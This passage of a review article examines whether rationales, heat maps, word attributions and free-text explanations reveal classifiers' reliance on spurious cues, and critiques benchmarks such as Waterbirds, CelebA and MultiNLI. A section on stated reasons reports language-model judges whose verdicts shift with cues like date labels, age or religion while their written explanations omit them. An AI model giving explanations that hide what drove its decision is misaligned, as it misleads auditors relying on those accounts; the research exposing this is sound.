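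### When an identity word is part of the evidence

Counting every identity word in such rationales as an error would be a mistake, because the same word can be a shortcut in one comment, such as the one about the neighbours, and evidence in another. "Muslims should not be allowed to vote" is toxic because of whom it names, whereas "Toddlers should not be allowed to vote" is not toxic. "Muslims" is therefore part of the evidence, and a rationale that left it out would be incomplete.

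Researchers also disagree about offensive words. Chuang and colleagues treat them as a possible source of bias because people also use them to express closeness or emphasis. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) excludes comments with slurs from its tests because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence of toxicity. A heat map that highlights a slur could therefore count as a sign of possible bias in one study and as a correct explanation in another.

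In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) argue against sorting attributes strictly into spurious and genuine. They estimate how much an attribute *a* affects the label on average,

$$\mathrm{TE}_a = P(y=1 \mid do(a=1)) - P(y=1 \mid do(a=0))$$

where *do*(*a* = 1) means that somebody edits the text to include the attribute. They then train the model so that the same edit changes its output by about the same amount. If adding an identity word makes annotators 5 percentage points more likely to call a comment toxic, the model's output should also rise by 5 points, instead of staying the same.

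This avoids a yes-or-no decision about each word, but an average still hides the difference between the comment about soup and the one about voting. It also treats the annotators' labels as correct, so if annotators react to the identity word itself, the estimate includes their bias.

### Distracting sentences at test time

In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested select-then-predict models by adding a clearly irrelevant sentence to each test example without changing the right answer. For example, they might add "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's appearance. This is not strictly a group shift, because no such sentences appeared in training, but the added sentence points to the wrong label, as a shortcut does in a minority group.

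The study covered five tasks: checking claims (FEVER), two kinds of questions about a passage (MultiRC and SQuAD), and judging a beer's appearance and a hotel's cleanliness from reviews. One select-then-predict model, VIB, samples its rationale during training, while the other, SPECTRA, computes it without randomness. All the models used BERT. Random words or unrelated Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only one or two points, but sentences written to mislead did much more damage. The table gives accuracy before and after adding them, or F1 for SQuAD, in per cent:

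| Task | Full input | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The rationale models' scores fell less than the full-input model's on every task except hotels. However, they often started lower, so a smaller fall did not always leave them ahead. On SQuAD, the full-input model still scored highest after the attack, and on MultiRC the three models were almost level. Both rationale models had a large advantage only on the beer reviews, where the full-input model did worse than the 68.9% accuracy of always giving the more common label.

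A rationale model's accuracy depended largely on whether it selected the distractor. When the distractor was at the start of the passage in FEVER, VIB selected it 56% of the time. Its accuracy was 91.1% when it selected the relevant evidence without the distractor, 83.3% when it selected both and 73.6% when it selected only the distractor.

For the hotel reviews, one word was enough to mislead the predictor, which may explain the fall of 35 points even though VIB selected an average of only 18.4% of the distractor's words. When Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. It selected "old" or "new" 50% of the time, and in the beer reviews it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time.

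The position of the distractor sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1% to 40.9% when the distractor came at the start, but only to 72.1% when it came at the end.

### Training on human rationales

Distractors lowered VIB's scores more after Chen and colleagues trained its selector on passages that people had marked as evidence. The drop grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC, and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. On MultiRC, F1 against the human rationales rose from 15.8% to 36.1%, but the model also selected the distractor more often, in 58.7% of cases instead of 35.8%.

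Human rationales made little difference to the final predictions under attack, where the two versions differed by at most 1.2 points on any of the three tasks. Training on human rationales raised the scores on ordinary examples, but the distractors cancelled the gain, probably because they reuse words from the claim or question and so resemble the sentences people mark.

Training that required fewer resources worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and taught the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, VIB's accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, close to its accuracy without distractors. The share of cases in which it selected the evidence and avoided the distractor rose from 32% to 65%.

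### Robust predictions with unstable rationales

But a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a good rationale. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, looked for short strings of words that change the rationale without changing the prediction. They inserted five words at each of five places in a text, using the model's gradients to find the most disruptive ones. They then measured the rationales only on examples where the prediction stayed the same.

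All five kinds of select-then-predict model in the study were vulnerable. In the affected beer reviews, one model shifted to punctuation and meaningless words 57.0% of the time, and another shifted to text about something other than appearance 48.1% of the time. Neither using BERT nor training on human rationales solved the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one of these models on altered texts to make its predictions robust. This did not make its rationales significantly more stable on either dataset they tried, and in one case the rationales became less stable. The attack is a worst case because it requires full access to the model, so ordinary users would rarely encounter such strings. Still, it shows that good accuracy under attack, or in a minority group, does not establish that the selected words are good evidence.

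### Explanations in free text

Language models can also write free-text explanations of their answers. These explanations do not restrict what the model reads, so any benefit must come from training the model to write them or from having it write them before the answer.

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) fine-tuned six models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label followed by an explanation, and compared them with models trained to give only the label. One task was to classify sentence pairs into three classes, as in MultiNLI, and the other was to answer commonsense questions.

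To build their groups, they searched the training data for words that predicted a label more often than chance. In the sentence pairs, "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" predicted contradiction, and "outdoors" predicted entailment. The hard test group contained the 333 pairs in which such words predicted only wrong labels, and the easy group contained the 76 in which they predicted the right one.

Explanations helped most when there was little training data. With 1,000 training pairs, the larger version of BART scored 73.8% on the hard group, and explanations raised this by 2.0 points (standard error 0.9). When Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations among the pairs, accuracy fell by 2.5 points, so the benefit depended on their content. With more data, explanations tended to make the models rely more on the shortcuts, although larger models usually fared better than smaller ones of the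 same family. On the commonsense questions, explanations had little clear benefit even with few examples.

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) found larger gains with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They put the explanation before the answer and selected 1,000 training examples so that a cue, such as a plural first noun, always went with one label. In the test data, the cue did not reliably predict the label. On sentence pairs, the cue lowered accuracy by an average of 20.3 points after ordinary training and 4.9 points after training with explanations. The average correlation between the cue and the predictions fell from 0.49 to 0.18.

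The benefit of explanations depended on the cue. When long posts were always offensive in training, accuracy at detecting offensive posts was 50.4% after ordinary training and 53.4% after training with explanations, both hardly better than guessing.

The two studies differ in model size, the strength of the shortcut and whether the explanation comes before the answer, so it is hard to say which difference accounts for the larger gains. *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2023) also concludes that asking for explanations helps with difficult sentence pairs by weakening superficial cues. But a more robust model may still write unfaithful explanations. Ludan and colleagues do not claim that the human explanations they used are faithful to the model, and treat them only as an extra training signal.

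### Word attributions in newer language models

Wang and colleagues tested whether word attributions reveal bias in toxicity classifiers, including Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models. They took comments from CivilComments that mention a race, gender or religion, and swapped the identity word for those of other groups. Their measure for one comment is

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g'} f\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

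where *f* is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted, and *x* with the superscript *g′* is the comment with one of the *m* other identities. If the probability of "toxic" is 70% for a comment about Muslims, 50% with "Christians" and 56% with "Jews", the value is 70 − 53 = 17 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether the predicted probability changed more when the identity word had a high attribution and was swapped for another. The L2 norm of the gradient was among the best methods for Qwen3-4B. They ranked 4,000 predictions on comments about race by this attribution. Swapping the identity changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half. Averaging the gradient's values worked much less well than taking the norm, as it did with the planted words that Bastings and colleagues used.

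Asking a language model to find the bias was less reliable. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of these predictions when asked directly whether each relied on bias or stereotypes, and the swap affected those less than the rest. It did better when asked to pick a five-word rationale from each comment. The average change was 3.55 points if the rationale included an identity word and 1.49 points if it did not.

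Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping identities in a set of validation comments and measuring how much the predictions changed. Neither approach did better than chance at ranking the models by differences in error rates between groups. An attribution on an identity word can therefore help find individual predictions that depend on that word, but it doesn't indicate which model has the best worst-group accuracy. A prediction that changes with the identity also isn't always wrong, as the comment about voting shows.

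Wang and colleagues excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering. In those models, attributions went mostly to the reasoning steps instead of the comment, so a low score on an identity word would not show that the word had no effect on the model's answer.

### Stated reasons and tool use

Models' written reasons have done poorly in tests that change only a cue. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two answers, one labelled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. The experimenters then switched the labels. On a set of explanatory answers, the switch shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points and Gemini's by 16, towards the answer labelled 2025. The models' explanations did not mention the labels.

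*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that the author's stated age influenced language models' verdicts, but their explanations almost never acknowledged it. Ethnicity had no stable effect on the verdicts, yet a few models' explanations mentioned it. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed the effect of age and might have suspected an effect of ethnicity.

These experiments start from a cue that somebody already suspects, whereas *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for cues. A language model proposes attributes that might matter and writes versions of each input that differ in one of them. The procedure then looks for attributes that change the decision but do not appear as a justification in the model's reasoning. In one example, one sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, although the financial details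 were identical. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested in these studies, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

Researchers have also applied the groups of Sagawa and colleagues to agents, which are language models that can use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They gave every factual question an irrelevant tag that looked like a web-index reference. They then tested the agent on school mathematics problems with and without the tag.

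The agent searched the web in 40.1% of problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. An agent trained without the tag did so in 1.5% and 0.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so worst-group accuracy would hardly have revealed the shortcut. The agent could run a useless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. Another cue had a strong effect when at least 80% of the training examples containing it were search questions, and almost no effect at 70%. Each result comes from a single training run.

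Yang and colleagues measured only tool calls and accuracy but did not test any explanations. Their pairs of prompts would suit such a test because they show on which problems the agent searches only when the tag is present. A researcher could check whether the agent's reasoning on those problems mentions the tag, and whether word attributions for the decision to search highlight it.

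## Do the benchmarks measure reliance on a shortcut?

The agent with the irrelevant tag used a shortcut without losing much accuracy. A model can also do badly on a minority group without using the shortcut, and anyone who checks a heat map against group accuracies will then misjudge the heat map.

### Other causes of a low score

A network may do poorly on a minority group because the group has too few examples to learn from, harder examples, or a label that is rare in the whole dataset. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the last cause by showing networks each class equally often, without using any information about the shortcut. On CivilComments, where only 11.3% of comments are toxic, this raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5%. Balancing the groups raised it to 72.0%, so balancing the classes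 achieved more than half of that gain without identity labels. Balancing the classes by discarding comments lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.2%, probably because so much data was lost. LaBonte and colleagues also found that class balance accounts for much of the benefit of last-layer retraining on CelebA and CivilComments.

Class balancing makes a network more likely to predict "toxic" or "blond". That raises its accuracy on a minority group with that label, even if the network uses the shortcut as much as before.

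Wrong labels do the most damage in small groups. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images, and the two disagreed about blond hair in 101. CelebA also contains duplicate photographs, and its blond labels differ in 112 of 5,068 duplicate pairs. Random errors in about 1.1% of images would produce that rate. If dark-haired men had errors at the same rate, about 750 would be labelled "blond", which is more than half of the 1,387 training images labelled as blond men. The real number is probably lower, since people rarely mistake black hair for blond. But a network that judged hair colour perfectly and ignored gender would still lose accuracy on "blond men" because of the wrong labels.

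Waterbirds may have a similar problem. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes its waterbirds as seabirds, such as gulls and terns, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) also marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water species, though all three are land songbirds. Their names all contain the letters "tern", so a careless text search for terns could explain the error. If Waterbirds has the same error, these three of its 200 species make up roughly 6% of its "waterbirds", and a network that correctly classifies a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird is marked wrong in the worst group.

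The score also depends on how researchers train the network. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 64.9%, and Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%. Part of the difference is probably that Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, their result for ordinary training fell by an average of 15.6 points across four benchmarks. Researchers studying heat maps therefore have to measure their own networks rather than rely on a published score.

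### Three conditions for a valid benchmark

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) asked whether the benchmarks agree with one another. They first compared published results for many training methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of images of everyday objects in settings such as grass or water. Results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even those on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly.

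They then examined eight common benchmarks with 22 methods: Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI, NICO++, MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors), CheXpert (chest X-rays, with the patient's race and gender as shortcuts) and ImageNetBG (nine broad classes of object on natural backgrounds). Their results also include coloured digits. They set three conditions:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
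- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third condition needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare an ERM network with one trained on reweighted data, in which each example counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

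$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

The probabilities are those that each network gives to the right labels in the worst test group. If the ERM network gives the right label a probability of 0.20 for a typical image and the reweighted network gives it 0.75, *K* is log(3.75), or 1.32, the published value for Waterbirds. (The published values are too small to be totals over a whole group, so they are presumably averages per example.)

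For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies. They measured a benchmark's convergent validity by how steeply this correlation fell as the difference in *K* grew. Waterbirds has a convergent validity of 0.41 and differs from CelebA by 1.07 in *K*, so its correlation with CelebA should be about 0.44 lower than with a benchmark that has the same *K* as Waterbirds.

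They also built two datasets to check the procedure. Citybirds puts the birds of Waterbirds on urban and rural scenes, so it should behave like Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants asks whether a photograph shows an animal or a plant, and the supposed shortcut is whether it comes from Asia or Europe. Its groups are the same sizes as those of Waterbirds, but the shortcut is useless in practice. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could tell animals from plants but could only guess the region.

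| Benchmark | *K* | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
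| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three conditions. This is unsurprising, because the version Bell and colleagues used has no background labels and the methods had to treat the classes as groups. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third condition. The other benchmarks meet all three, including NICO++, which has a *K* of −0.47. But Bell and colleagues set no fixed thresholds, and MetaShift passes even though its figures in two of the columns are not far above ImageNetBG's.

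The conclusion about MultiNLI is the least certain. Bell and colleagues warn that *K* depends on the model, so values for BERT and for image networks are not comparable. They leave CivilComments out of a later test for this reason, but most of the benchmarks they compare MultiNLI with use image networks. Reweighting may also be a poor way to judge this dataset. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group-balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by only 2 points, while group DRO raised it by about 10.

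Eight methods came first on at least one of the eleven datasets. Even Waterbirds and Citybirds had different winners, although the Citybirds winner was only 0.3 points behind on Waterbirds. Choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest *K* gave the best outcome, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets.

### Uneven accuracy with no usable shortcut

The Animals vs. Plants row of the table is the most useful for testing explanations. Its ERM networks had almost no way to use the region, yet their accuracy still varied across groups by 6.5 points, about half as much as on Waterbirds. Something else must have caused that variation, and the obvious candidates are small groups and unequal classes. Differences in accuracy between groups are therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless they are large.

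*K* has the same ambiguity, because giving more weight to a small group can improve a network's performance on that group whether or not there is a shortcut. But group size alone is unlikely to explain the Waterbirds result, because *K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants, which had identical group sizes. Bell and colleagues also covered the Waterbirds backgrounds with increasing amounts of noise, and *K* fell, as expected if the networks use the background.

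### Shortcuts learned early and late

Waterbirds also represents only one kind of shortcut. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* that Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and a simple shortcut that networks learn very early in training. They built two harder datasets. SpuCoAnimals has landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, each with a typical background. SpuCoSun has four types of scene, each with a typical kind of added object, such as sports equipment in recreational scenes.

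The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last two columns give the best method that guesses the training groups and the best that receives the true ones:

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | ERM | Guessed groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0 | 64.9 | 70.1 |
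| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 29.3 | 65.9 | 69.9 |

These differences reflect more than reliance on the shortcut. In SpuCoSun, each minority group makes up only 0.5% of its class, so lack of data is also a serious problem. Worst-group accuracy also tends to fall by chance as the number of groups grows. If every group had a true accuracy of 70% and 250 test images, the worst of four would score about 67% on average and the worst of 16 about 65%.

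A second version of SpuCoSun gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the shortcut. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version. In the slow version, it may also be a basketball or a tennis ball, so the shortcut takes longer to learn. Methods that guess the groups mostly did worse with the slow shortcut. *Just Train Twice*, which treats the mistakes of a briefly trained network as the minority examples, fell from 63.5% to 55.8%. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network with a slow shortcut already uses some of the core feature early in training, so its early mistakes no longer identify the minority groups.

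Heat maps may have a similar problem. A network that relies almost entirely on the background is an easy case, and a method that exposes this reliance may do worse on a network that uses both the background and other features.

### Availability and predictivity

A feature's correlation with the label in the training data doesn't determine whether a network will use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

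They tested this with artificial data built from two hidden features. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut somewhat less often, but the shortcut had a larger influence on the input values. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the shortcut's influence on the input was large enough, the networks relied more on it than on the core feature, although it was the worse predictor. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images with a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

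They also derived a rule for a simplified two-layer network. Let *a* be a feature's strength in the input and μ a number that rises with its predictivity. In a network with the common ReLU activation, the feature with the larger product *a*μ has more influence. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28 and one of 80% to 0.84, so the less predictive feature has more influence once it is more than 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5, times as strong in the input. A purely linear network does not have this bias.

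Using images from Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where it contradicted the bird fell far more than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these images recovered when the researchers shrank the background, removed patches of it or took away its colour.

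Two datasets with the same 95% correlation can therefore produce networks that rely on the shortcut to very different degrees, so an experimenter cannot use the correlation to decide what a faithful heat map should show.

### When a faithful heat map counts as wrong

Suppose a collection of ordinary photographs has 1,000 waterbirds on water, nearly all swimming, and 50 on land, nearly all walking. Network A uses only the bird. It was trained on too few walking birds to recognise them well, so it gets 95% of the waterbirds on water right and 60% of those on land. Network B recognises swimming and walking birds equally well but also uses the background, and it happens to have the same two accuracies.

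A faithful heat map marks only the bird for network A and marks some background for network B. An evaluator who takes the 35-point gap as proof that both networks use the background would conclude that the faithful map for network A hides a shortcut, and would give credit to a map that wrongly marked the grass.

Swapping the backgrounds while leaving the birds unchanged separates the two networks:

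| Accuracy on waterbirds (%) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, on land (original) | 60 | 60 |
| Same birds, moved to water | 60 | 95 |
| Swimming, on water (original) | 95 | 95 |
| Same birds, moved to land | 95 | 60 |

Real networks will often fall in between. If moving the walking birds to water raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, the background would account for 15 points of the gap and the birds themselves for the other 20. Moving the walking birds to a different land scene as well would show whether the cutting and pasting itself affects the network. Retraining on more photographs of waterbirds on land would probably help both networks, so it would not separate the causes.

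Swapping backgrounds doesn't have to take much work. Roder and Schweighofer trained a detector to separate birds from backgrounds across the whole Waterbirds training set, using 287 images that one person marked by hand in a little over four hours.

### Removing cues from text

For text, a language model can remove the cue by rewriting the sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate this for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. They first check whether a classifier predicts the cue's usual label too often when the cue is present and that label is wrong. This is the same kind of evidence as worst-group accuracy, and they note that it could reflect confounds. They then have GPT-4o remove the cue with as small an edit as possible, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. Finally, they measure how far the classifier's probability for the cue's usual label falls.

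Of ten MultiNLI cues that predicted a label, removing the cue changed BERT's predictions for nine and RoBERTa's for six. The cue that affected neither model was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, which correlated strongly with contradiction. Removing three other contradiction cues changed BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's. A heat map that gives those three cues no weight would therefore be right for RoBERTa and wrong for BERT, although the dataset and its groups are the same.

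One of the nine cues that BERT used is negation in the second sentence. So MultiNLI may still be usable for testing explanations of BERT, even if it is a poor benchmark for ranking training methods, as Bell and colleagues concluded.

The edits are less exact than a background swap. Of 100 edits checked, 94 kept the right label. Ravuru and Srivastava add that no edit can hold everything else in a sentence fixed. They also note that when several cues occur together, their procedure removes them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any single cue.

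Most new work still uses the older datasets and worst-group accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses Waterbirds and CelebA, and Park and colleagues included MultiNLI. Some recent benchmarks are stricter. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies shortcuts in the memory of AI agents, includes a correlation only if a statistical test and a direct edit of the data both indicate that it is spurious.
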